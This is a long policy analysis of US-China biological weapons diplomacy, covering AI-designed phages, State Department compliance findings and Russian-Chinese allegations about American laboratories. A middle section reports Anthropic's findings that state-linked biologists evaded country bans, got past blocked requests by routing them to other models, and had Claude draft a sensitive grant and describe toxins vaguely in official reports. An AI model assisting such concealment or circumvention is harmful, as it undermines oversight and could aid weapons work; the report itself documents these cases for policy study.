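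These results do not necessarily apply to a state. The same report leaves open whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices, and notes that data on governments' use of AI is often classified. There are reasons to think a state would benefit differently. AI-generated biological designs often fail, so somebody has to build and test them. Testing is very difficult for an amateur but routine for a well-equipped laboratory, which could use AI to try more ideas in less time. A program might also need fewer people, which would make it easier to hide. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet program came from scientists who defected, such as Ken Alibek, a senior official who left in 1992.

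In 2025, American scientists still saw firm limits on what AI could design. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies study requested by the US Department of Defense, examined how biological AI tools could both increase and reduce risks. Models learn from experimental data. The study's example is AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 200,000 that scientists had already worked out in laboratories. Data of that quality does not exist for every question. A summary figure in the study describes biological models as limited in their ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, which a weapons designer would need to know.

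AI companies have become less confident since then. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* said that tests had clearly shown the company's 2025 models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer offer that assurance about its current models. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the current models do help. The lost assurance concerns trained scientists, the kind of people a state program employs. Anthropic has also published a risk report with a chapter on the production of novel chemical and biological weapons.

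*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI does not change a government's basic calculation about biological weapons. In Lewis's view, they are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the side that releases them. AI helps with design, which was not the main obstacle. He exaggerates when he writes that nobody has used such weapons except in attacks on a salad bar and a subway car, since Japan used them in China during the Second World War. His argument about incentives is still good. If AI leaves these weapons unattractive, governments give up almost nothing by renouncing them, but the promise also prevents very little. The promise would be more valuable if AI one day made the weapons easier to control, but it would probably also be harder to obtain by then, because each side would have something to give up.

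### Viruses designed by a model

The clearest demonstration of AI's progress in design involved viruses that are harmless to people. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They posted the work in September 2025 as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, and *Science* published it in August 2026. News coverage in August often treated the result as new, but both versions report the same study.

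King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design new phages. These models learn patterns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns from text. The template was a well-studied phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has only 11 genes. The models generated around 700,000 candidates, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses*. The team made 285 of them in the laboratory, and 16 worked, all different from any known natural phage. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. The researchers hope to treat infections this way.

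The study shows that a model can write a whole viral genome that works. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that this does not show AI can design a virus that would cause a pandemic. Tom Ellis of Imperial College London called this genome the smallest and easiest to design and make. The genome of the COVID-19 virus is six times as long, and he guessed that the task would be about a hundred times harder. Few of the designs worked, so they were of little use until skilled people had built and tested them.

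Experts disagree about how worried to be. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in *Science*, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not". Brian Hie, who led the research, points out that natural pathogens are easier to obtain and produce than anything AI might design, and considers them the greater danger, according to Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). His team released Evo 2 free of charge, but left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. That precaution depends on the developer's good intentions, and a state can develop its own model.

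These genomes existed as complete designs before anyone made a virus, so whether design alone can count as "development" is a practical question for a joint statement.

### State-supported biologists and Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which biologists used the company's model, Claude, for work that could support a weapons program. All of the biologists got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

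In the case closest to military work, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request. The service the scientists used to reach Claude later sent such questions to other companies' models, and Claude helped edit written results from the research.

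Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, for a laboratory associated with a state. The filters let it through because the project was about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved government-supported, mainly medical research on venoms and toxins. One of these researchers told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports.

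Anthropic concluded that state-linked scientists are doing significant dual-use research with its models and often know that it is dual-use. It did not conclude that any of them was building a weapon. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and said its findings were not a sign of an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

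Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, went further. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Nothing Anthropic published establishes that. The secrecy and the military institute are reasons for suspicion, but scientists in a country that Anthropic blocks have to hide their location whatever they are working on. Anthropic named no countries, so the cases also don't show whether China or any other state is complying with the BWC.

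Paxton, writing for NTI, concludes more cautiously that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Anthropic had to guess at intent from the type of research, the institution and the efforts at concealment. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. The company says most researchers in the Soviet program believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them its real aim. Only the few people who direct a program could therefore knowingly keep or break a promise about its purpose, and they are the people an outsider is least likely to observe.

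### Where does biodefense end?

The same problem makes a promise hard to draft. Health officials would like to have an AI model that predicts which changes would make a virus more contagious or help it escape a vaccine, since they could prepare a new vaccine before those changes occurred in nature. The same predictions would be useful to anyone planning an attack. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), which summarizes the National Academies' study, explains that AI tools that can help scientists design treatments and vaccines could also help someone design harmful agents.

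A promise never to use AI to predict or design dangerous traits would deprive both governments of some of their best means of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better detection of pathogens and faster development of vaccines and drugs as probably a key defense against AI-assisted attacks. Neither government is likely to abandon that work, especially if it suspects the other of continuing it. Lewis gives an older example of the same difficulty, in which officials considered restricting breweries because a weapons program can use brewing equipment.

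The alternative is to ban the work only when its purpose is hostile, as Article I does. That would allow vaccine research to continue, along with any other work a government was willing to call vaccine research. An explicit exception for biodefense would make this worse, because each side would read it broadly for itself and narrowly for its rival.

Drafters might try to separate computer work from laboratory work. The White House made a similar distinction in its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, which covers making a dangerous agent that AI helped design. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, takes part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The distinction is fairly clear and protects most vaccine modeling, but in a joint statement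 about AI it would leave out the stage at which AI contributes most.

A third possibility is to allow the work but require each government to tell the other which institutions are doing it. Neither would have to prove that its intentions were peaceful. Disclosure would face the same objection Mahley raised against the 2001 protocol, that governments need to keep their defenses secret.

### Three possible wordings

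The following texts are the author's own illustrations. Neither government has proposed them.

A reaffirmation could be a single sentence:

> The United States and China reaffirm that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the development of biological and toxin weapons by any means, including artificial intelligence.

An AI-specific renunciation would describe each government's own conduct:

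> Neither country will use artificial intelligence to design, develop or produce biological or toxin weapons, or knowingly help anyone else do so. This commitment covers work done only on computers.

A renunciation with a biodefense transparency clause would keep that text and add:

> Each country will tell the other every year which of its military and biodefense institutions use artificial intelligence to predict or design harmful traits in biological agents, and for what protective purpose.

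To compare the treaty with a promise about AI, suppose an army medical institute trains a model to predict how a virus might escape the current vaccine. Its scientists want to prepare a better vaccine and do not make any altered virus. Two years later, the general staff asks for the same predictions from the same model because it wants a weapon that an enemy's vaccine would not stop.

| Wording | The vaccine project | The general staff's request | What the other government learns |
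|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmation | Permitted | Forbidden, though officials could argue that computer work is still research | Nothing |
| AI-specific renunciation | Permitted | Forbidden as soon as design of the weapon begins, even on a computer | Nothing |
| Renunciation with transparency clause | Permitted if the government reports it; hiding it breaks the promise | Forbidden as soon as design of the weapon begins, even on a computer | The institute's name and the stated purpose, but not the general staff's request |

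Reaffirming the BWC would be the easiest option to agree on, but also the most open to criticism as redundant. It might help if other BWC members later adopted the same language. An AI-specific renunciation would settle whether research is covered and would also cover deliberate help to others, but an outsider would still need to know why an institute was running an AI model before calling it a violation.

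The transparency clause would add to Article I because a government could break it without any hostile purpose, by leaving an institute off the list. If either country's intelligence services found an unreported military project of this kind in the other country, officials could complain about the omission without having to prove what the project was for. The clause would not expose a weapons program hidden inside a reported laboratory, and a program run in complete secrecy would come to light only if somebody found it.

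The clause would also be the hardest to negotiate. The yearly CBM forms already cover biodefense programs, but they do not require a government to single out its AI work for its main rival. Military officials on both sides would object that the list shows an adversary which laboratories to spy on. The two governments could reduce this danger by reporting only the institution and the general purpose, but such a vague description would also make it easier to pass off weapons research as vaccine work.

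## What does the United States say about China's compliance?

Any joint promise would have to fit with what each government already says about the other. The United States says that China ran a biological weapons program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s and never admitted it. It does not publicly accuse China of having a program today, but it says that some research at Chinese military institutes "raises concerns" under the BWC. China replies that it complies with the treaty and has never had a biological weapons program.

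Washington makes these charges in its compliance report, the State Department's yearly public assessment of whether states keep their arms control agreements. Congress requires the report by mid-April each year (Loftis, 2020, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*). The department writes it with the agreement of the intelligence agencies and consults the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison of two editions. The report's wording on China is therefore the government's agreed position, and a small change in it may come from bargaining between agencies as well as from new evidence. The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, appears to be the latest, as no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December.

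### How the wording changed, 2019 to 2025

American officials first raised questions about China's compliance in the 1993 edition, but not every later edition included them; the 2018 biological chapter covered only Russia. The department included China again in 2019, writing that it had engaged "in biological activities with potential dual-use applications", which raised concerns about its compliance. The department also said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated its old weapons program. The entry on China has included both complaints ever since.

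The 2020 edition gave new details of concerns that the department said it had held "for many years", according to The Washington Times (2020). A year later the department dropped the word "potential" from its description of dual-use work. The Washington Times (2021) took this as a sign that American intelligence had learned something new about the research. That may be right, but the edit is weak evidence for it, because "dual-use" already refers to what work could be used for and "potential" had added little. The 2022 edition also left the word out.

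The change in 2023 was larger. The U.S. State Department (2023) wrote that China "continued to engage in biological activities with potential BW [biological weapons] applications". The new phrase refers specifically to weapons, while "dual-use" describes a great deal of ordinary research on dangerous germs. But it still does not mean that anyone in China was pursuing those applications.

In 2024 the department added a reference to "possible development of toxins for military purposes", quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. This comes closer to alleging a breach than anything in the earlier wording, because Article I forbids development but not research.

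The U.S. State Department (2025) then used slightly weaker wording. It found that China "previously engaged" in activities with potential weapons applications, including "research of toxins for potential military purposes". The verb is now in the past tense, and "research" has replaced "development". But the same entry describes toxin and biotechnology work by Chinese military medical institutions in 2024, so "previously" may refer only to the year under review. The department does not explain the change. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably cite it as a softer finding, and an American diplomat could reply that the concern remains.

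### Stated concern and a finding of violation

The 2025 edition discusses four countries under the BWC and does not treat them alike.

| Country | Judgment in the 2025 edition | What the department claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "Maintains an offensive biological warfare program"; violates Articles I and II | A program exists now, and grew out of the Soviet one |
| North Korea | "Has an offensive BW program"; violates Articles I and II | A dedicated national program exists now |
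| Iran | "Has not abandoned its intention" to work on agents for offensive purposes; concerns under Article I | An intention exists, but not whether leaders have ordered anyone to keep the option open |
| China | Work with "potential BW applications" raises concerns under Article I; too little information to judge Article II | Research of uncertain purpose takes place, and a program existed in the past |

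The department defines a state program as a "leadership-approved effort" intended to obtain biological agents for use, or potential use, as weapons. To find that one exists, it needs evidence about what a country's leaders decided and why. Governments rarely publish such evidence, which would normally come from intercepted messages, informants or documents. To raise a concern, the department needs to show only that somebody did work that could contribute to a weapon and that the country's government hasn't explained it. An analyst can often establish both from scientific journals and the yearly CBM forms.

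The department claims less about China's current intentions than about Iran's. It does not say publicly what China's leaders want from the toxin research. It is much firmer about the past, and "assesses" that China had an offensive program.

The department does revise its findings. In 2019 it said only that it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed what it inherited from the Soviet weapons program, which is close to what it now says about China. By 2021 it had found that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program" and was in violation, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress that quotes the finding. It did not make the same finding about China, although relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse and officials had little reason to soften their judgment of China. This suggests that the agencies either lack proof of a current Chinese program or disagree about what their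 evidence means. China could still have a program, because a well-hidden one would produce the same result.

The lower grade also makes a joint statement more feasible. An American president could hardly reaffirm the ban alongside a government that the State Department had found in violation without first explaining why that government's commitment was worth having. With China, a joint statement about what both countries will do in future would fit the American position, but a declaration that both have always complied would contradict it, and Chinese officials may well want such a declaration.

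### The program that China says it never had

According to the 2025 edition, China's past program reportedly made weapons from two toxins and from the bacteria that cause four diseases, including anthrax and plague. The department writes that "historical information suggests" production took place at two sites, in Beijing and in the central Chinese city of Lingbao. It published no documents or witness testimony to support these claims, and words such as "reportedly" show that it is less sure of these details than of the program's existence.

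The entry also gets a date wrong. It says production at the two sites took place before China signed the BWC "in 1972", but China joined only in 1984. The date matters because a program that ended before 1984 would not have broken the BWC, while one that continued until the late 1980s would have broken Article I for several years.

The United States has given different dates for China's biological weapons program. The Arms Control Association notes that the 1993 edition alleged that activities had continued after China joined. An earlier American report, quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview*, referred only to a program "prior to acceding to the Convention in 1984". In 2022 the State Department said that offensive work had lasted until 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022). The 2023 and 2025 editions give the end date as "at least the late 1980s". New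 intelligence may explain the differences, but outsiders cannot determine whether it does.

The places named also vary between reports. The report that the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes named a military medical institute in Beijing and a vaccine maker in Lanzhou as having possible links to the program. China describes the institute as a biodefense laboratory. The 2025 edition does not mention Lanzhou in its entry on China. This difference makes the public case harder to follow, though it is not a contradiction, since a facility with possible links need not have produced weapons.

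China says it has never had an active biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association, and its CBM filings are consistent with that. The State Department says that China has never disclosed past offensive work in those filings and has not acknowledged the program in private diplomatic talks either.

The two governments are therefore deadlocked over Article II. The United States says there is no information to show that China destroyed its old weapons or converted the material. China denies ever having had such weapons, so it could not produce records of destroying them without admitting to more than three decades of false filings. If the denial is true, those records do not exist, and no other document could satisfy the United States.

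### Toxin research and what the forms leave out

The US charge about present-day work is based on toxin research. In 2023 the State Department wrote that Chinese military medical institutions had conducted research to "identify, test, and characterize diverse families of potent toxins". It said China's CBM filings omitted this work, as well as other research at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, on pathogens and on toxins from sea and land animals. The 2024 edition of its report put more weight on marine toxins. Banerjee reports in *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, that this edition described army research organizations as both conducting and directing military research on them.

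Such research could produce an antidote as easily as a weapon, and an army medical institute would have an obvious reason to study poisons that might harm its soldiers.

The department's definition of a weapons program lists four kinds of activity, at least one of which a program would probably include: work on agents or devices for spreading them; production facilities; training, doctrine or plans for using them; and actual use. The only current Chinese activity described in the 2025 entry is research with potential applications, which might or might not belong to the first kind. The entry mentions no devices, training, plans or present-day production site. The entry on Russia, by contrast, describes renovations at a named military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons.

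The Washington Times (2024) also cited as evidence a 2014 article in the *Journal of Applied Biomedicine* that identified three kinds of marine toxin as potential biological weapons. A Chinese state science foundation funded the research. The article shows that Chinese scientists know the military potential of these toxins, as specialists in other countries presumably do. But researchers secretly developing such a weapon would be unlikely to discuss it in an international journal, so the article fits a defensive interest at least as well as an offensive one.

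The gap in the CBM filings is more troubling, though less clear than it looks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that its filings cover biodefense research. The toxin research would seem to belong in that category if it is meant to protect soldiers, but China may see no duty to report it if it regards the work as ordinary medicine. Nobody is responsible for settling such a disagreement, but a fuller Chinese filing would be the easiest way to answer the American charge.

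Chinese officials have instead questioned American motives. After the 2020 edition of the State Department's report, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Washington of "fabricating" issues and of "posturing as a judge or referee", according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. The referee criticism has some basis, since the State Department also assesses the United States and found it in compliance in 2019. Four years later Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told The Washington Times that the finding about China was false and part of an American habit of inventing threats as a pretext for containing other countries.

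### Meetings that did not take place

For a while the two governments consulted each other about such questions, as Article V requires. American officials raised BWC matters with China in 2017 and 2018. They then planned a video meeting for 2020, but the Chinese side did not appear, citing technical problems. According to The Washington Times, this was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such a meeting. The two sides rescheduled for early 2022, but China cancelled again.

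Later that year, on the sidelines of a BWC review conference in Geneva, American diplomats asked China to support their proposals for strengthening the treaty. The Chinese delegation showed interest but had no further substantive talks about China's own activities. In the 2023 edition, the State Department promised to "pursue substantive bilateral engagement" on the subject. By 2025 the department had dropped that promise and said only that it would monitor and report. The only diplomatic step it recorded for 2024 was that the United States raised China's interest in toxins and drug-based agents at the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

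A missed meeting proves little about weapons, because Beijing might avoid one either to hide something or because it sees no benefit in answering questions from a rival that has already published its suspicions. The lapse still matters for a joint statement, because negotiators would be drafting a promise about biological weapons with no recent record of talks on them, and at least one side would want its old questions answered first.

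### Claims about AI and the Chinese military

The State Department has made one public claim about AI in its entry on China. In 2025 it wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence and machine learning" tools to advance work related to biological weapons applications. In the preceding sentence, it wrote that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

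This claim is modest because it concerns what China could do with tools that anyone can obtain. The same is largely true of any country with competent biologists and computers. Yet The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", which the department had not written. Mistakes like this could matter, because a Chinese or American planner who believes that the other side is already using AI this way has a reason to start. Paxton's article for NTI argues that perception, more than capability, may drive the danger from AI and biological weapons.

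The Defense Department also reports to Congress every year on China's military power. According to *Chinese biological weapons program*, an online encyclopedia article, the 2023 edition said that China "continues to engage in biological activities with dual-use applications", which raised concerns about compliance. The State Department had used almost the same wording a year earlier, before it switched to the harsher phrase. The Defense Department seems to have repeated an agreed government position, so its report should not count as an independent finding.

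A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require a comprehensive assessment of how China uses biotechnology to modernize its armed forces. The assessment would cover subjects including gene editing, synthetic biology and the analysis of biological data, and specifically China's potential to develop biological weapons. The amendment itself contains no finding on that potential.

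### How outside analysts judge the evidence

Analysts who find the evidence thin can point out that little of it is public. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence for its accusations. The criticism applied to the whole edition, which also covered nuclear testing. The Federation's analysts suspected a political purpose because the Trump administration was leaving several arms control agreements at the time. That suspicion is weaker for the biological weapons charges against China, which administrations of both parties have made. The Biden administration kept the charges and made the wording harsher.

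*China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites the State Department's findings and the cancelled meetings, and warns that China could use its work in biotechnology against the United States and its allies in a crisis. It also criticizes secrecy over the origin of COVID-19, but in 2023 the State Department saw no connection between that issue and China's compliance with the BWC.

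Chinese military writing is another reason for worry. The encyclopedia article quotes a reference to "specific ethnic genetic attacks", meaning weapons designed to harm one population, and a professor at a Chinese military university who spoke in 2020 of the "huge war effectiveness" of such an attack. These remarks show that some officers have thought about biological warfare, but not whether they want such weapons or fear them. A 2021 study by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, cited in the article, traces Chinese interest to a sense of vulnerability, since more than 90 percent of the population belongs to one ethnic group.

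The public evidence supports roughly the grade the State Department chose. It gives good reasons to ask China about its military toxin research and its past, but it would not persuade a neutral reader that China has a weapons program now. The classified evidence may be stronger, but anyone without access to it has to decide how far to trust the American agencies, and China has no reason to trust them.

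### China's white paper and its call for inspections

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published in November by China's State Council Information Office, states that China "always fully and rigorously fulfills its international obligations", including those under the BWC. It says that the foreign, defense, science and other ministries share responsibility for carrying out the treaty. The paper thus denies the American charges in general terms, but its section on biology does not mention the alleged past program, the toxin research or the missing entries in the CBM filings.

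The section on chemical weapons is much more specific. It reports that China had received 701 international inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Under the BWC, China has no inspections to report and can offer little evidence of compliance beyond its own statements and the forms it submits.

China's white paper calls for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called such a mechanism "the most effective means to address compliance concerns" and urged "some countries" to stop obstructing it. The call for verification is China's best reply to the compliance reports, because the United States ended the last attempt to create inspections and then complained that it could not tell what China was doing.

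China can also support inspections at little risk as long as it expects Washington to block them. Its support was mixed when inspections looked possible. China said in a 2000 defense white paper that the BWC needed a verification mechanism, but when negotiators considered a draft protocol in 2001, it raised objections alongside Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States rejected the protocol that July, so China never had to decide whether to accept inspectors.

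## What do China and Russia say about American laboratories?

China responds to the American accusations with its own, many of which Russia shares. The two governments say the United States does military biological work it will not explain, at Fort Detrick in Maryland and in laboratories it funds abroad. In 2022 Russia went further and accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. No other country made that accusation outright at the treaty meeting Russia called, and most governments that took a position rejected it. China asked for answers and later voted for an investigation.

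### Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick was the center of the American biological weapons program from 1943 until Nixon ended it in 1969. An army institute there now does biodefense research. Chinese officials distrust the base because of its history and because the army runs the institute. They also point out that federal health inspectors halted some of the institute's research in 2019 over safety failures. In October 2021 Tan Kefei, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, urged Washington to be open about its "bio-military activities", according to Xinhua's *US criticized for clandestine bio-military activities* (2021).

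The 2019 shutdown is evidence of poor safety, which can occur in a laboratory doing peaceful work. The rest of the charge resembles the American complaint about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. In both cases the accuser can show that an army studies things that could become weapons, but not that it wants weapons. The United States has been fairly open about its biodefense work and publishes its yearly CBM forms, but some of that work is classified.

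### Two hundred laboratories abroad

In October 2021, the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers wrote of "over 200 US biological laboratories" operating opaquely outside American territory (China's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Tan repeated the figure three weeks later. In March 2022, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry gave a larger figure of 336 laboratories in 30 countries.

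The ministers attached no list. The totals appear to count places that have received American money, equipment or training. Most of these places belong to the host country's health or farming authorities. In Ukraine, for instance, the Pentagon says it has supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. The American armed forces also have their own medical research units overseas, which have worked with local scientists in Africa, South America and South East Asia, but these number far fewer than 200.

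Much of the money comes from the Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program, which grew out of an American effort, begun in 1991, to help former Soviet states secure or destroy the weapons they had inherited. That effort concentrated on nuclear weapons at first but soon covered chemical and biological sites too (Zanders, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, 2023). American officials also worried that weapons scientists who had lost their pay and status would sell their skills to other countries. The biological program pays for safer storage of dangerous germs, better laboratories, disease monitoring, training and joint research. It aims to make deadly outbreaks, whether natural or manmade, less likely (Lederer, 2022).

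Russia once took part in this kind of work. In 1994 it joined the United States, the European Union and Japan in setting up a center in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists civilian research to do. President Medvedev announced Russia's withdrawal in 2010.

The program is easy to suspect because it sends military money to laboratories that hold dangerous germs, some of them close to Russia's borders. It funds these laboratories because a theft or an accident seemed most likely there. A Russian or Chinese official who sees only the funding and the germs could describe it as a weapons program.

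### Georgia and Ukraine

An American-funded public health laboratory in Georgia was an early target. It opened outside Tbilisi, the capital, in 2011 and was later named after Richard Lugar, a US senator who had sponsored threat reduction. It has been accused of weapons research ever since. In 2018 Georgia and Germany organized a visit by foreign experts, who reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. The accusations continued, and Zanders writes that Russian disinformation also targeted Georgia's efforts to be open. Such a visit can reassure undecided governments, but a government that benefits from the accusation is unlikely to drop it.

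The charges about Ukraine concern projects under a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and the country's health ministry. The agreement's stated purpose was to prevent the spread of germs, technology and expertise that could help make biological weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites it as the legal basis for the projects Russia objects to.

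After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its officials said that captured documents exposed an American-funded military program, and that Ukrainian staff had destroyed germs to hide it. Zanders found that many of the supposedly secret documents had been on public websites for years, including the US embassy's site in Kyiv. The Ukrainians did destroy germs, but on the advice of the World Health Organization, which feared that an attack or careless soldiers might release them. Russia also had an obvious motive for making the charges. In May its ambassador justified the war to the UN Security Council by saying that the laboratories threatened Russia.

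### The Article V meeting

Russia then turned to the treaty's procedures. Article V requires the parties to consult one another, and they had later agreed that any of them could call a formal meeting to do so. Only Cuba had called one before, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The British chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion.

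On 13 June 2022 Russia sent the United States a set of questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on time that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and on 29 June requested a formal meeting. The meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August for procedural business and resumed behind closed doors from 5 to 9 September. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating parties, along with Syria, a signatory. China was one of four vice-chairs.

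Russia presented four kinds of evidence, as Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes them:

- an American patent that it said had possible uses in biological warfare;
- collections of germs in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the country's common diseases;
- a Turkish drone with equipment for spraying aerosols;
- the Pentagon's funding of Ukrainian laboratories.

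None of this evidence proves that a weapons program existed. A patent describes an invention that its owner may never build, and a country may keep samples of a rare disease so that doctors can recognize it. The funding was public. Under the general purpose criterion, Russia had to show that someone intended to use the germs as weapons, and it offered little evidence of that intent beyond its own reading of the documents.

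Lentzos sorted the participants by what they said in published papers and statements.

| Position on Russia's charges | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of violations | 1 (Russia) |
| Alleged no violation, but said there were questions to answer | 8, including China and Iran |
| Rejected the charges | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and its procedures without judging the charges | 12 |
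| Took no public position | 25 |
| Answered the charges | 2 (the United States and Ukraine) |

China did more to support Russia than most of the eight. It submitted its own list of questions for the United States and later signed a joint paper that described the matter as unresolved. Iran did not sign that paper. Chinese diplomats suggested that the United States had something to explain but did not say that it had broken the treaty, an approach Lentzos calls a "deft use of implication rather than assertion".

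The meeting ended without consensus, which was close to inevitable because a joint conclusion needed the agreement of everyone present, including the accuser and the accused. Russia also does not appear to have been seeking answers. Zanders reports that its delegation kept raising new issues, and that on the first day of the September session it was already circulating a draft statement deploring the result.

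### The Security Council vote

On 24 October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, which no country had done before. It also proposed a resolution to set up a commission of all 15 Council members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to investigate and report by 30 November. Lentzos notes that the 310-page dossier contained the same material Russia had shown in Geneva.

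A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, which undercut Russia's case. But he also said the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Nobody at the UN had inspected the laboratories, so its statements do not establish that no program existed.

In the Council's vote on 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, leaving it far short of the nine votes it needed. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022) records the abstainers' different reasons. Mexico said Russia had not met the treaty's demand for credible evidence and that no country should judge its own case. Norway had studied the documents and thought they pointed to legitimate, peaceful cooperation. Brazil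 said the conditions for an investigation did not exist "at the moment". The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before anyone set a precedent.

Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the charges lacked evidence. That is probably too strong. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates did not say so when they explained their votes, and Ghana said that a conclusive judgment on Ukraine's programs would need further assessment. Gabon gave no explanation that day, and a week earlier it had favored an investigation. But only Russia and China voted for this one.

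The three votes against were not vetoes. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the resolution has the nine votes it would otherwise need to pass. Zanders thinks the Council may have treated the matter as procedural, in which case a veto would not apply. He cites the president's announcement that the draft had failed to get enough votes, but a president would naturally say that about any draft with two supporters. Lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed with him. So the vote did not test whether a permanent member can block an investigation of itself.

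China's ambassador, Geng Shuang, said Russia's questions had not been fully answered and its request was "reasonable and legitimate". He spoke of "suspected" American activities and did not say that the United States had violated the treaty. He also said China opposed the development, stockpiling or use of biological weapons "by any country and under any circumstances".

### The Russian–Chinese joint statements

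China uses harsher language when it writes with Russia. *US slammed for breaking bioweapons protocol* (Zhang, 2021) reports that a Chinese spokesman called their October 2021 statement the first of its kind about the BWC. Presidents Xi and Putin returned to the subject on 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, and again in later statements.

| Date | Description of American activity | What the two governments asked for |
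|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Military biological activities that raise "serious concerns and questions" and endanger Russia and China | Information about work at home and abroad; support for verification talks |
| February 2022 | "Domestic and foreign bioweapons activities" that raise the same concerns | Proper reporting; support for verification talks |
| March 2023 | Activities that damage other countries' security | Clarification; no actions that violate the BWC |
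| May 2025 | Military biological activities that cause "concern" | An end to activities that threaten other states |

The word "bioweapons" in the February 2022 text would be close to an accusation of a breach, but it may be partly a result of translation. TASS's *US bioweapons activity poses threat to Russia, China* uses both "bioweapons" and the milder "military biological activity" for the same passage. The March 2023 wording, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China, Russia turn up the heat on US after Xi, Putin meet*, is more careful, because asking a country to refrain from violations is not quite accusing it of any.

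Xi and Putin issued another long statement in May 2024, which their ambassadors sent to the UN for circulation (United Nations, *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2024). A year later, the two countries had moved from requesting information to demanding that the United States and its allies "cease such activities", meaning work that threatens other countries (China's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2025). The demand presupposes that such work is going on, which China had avoided saying in Geneva.

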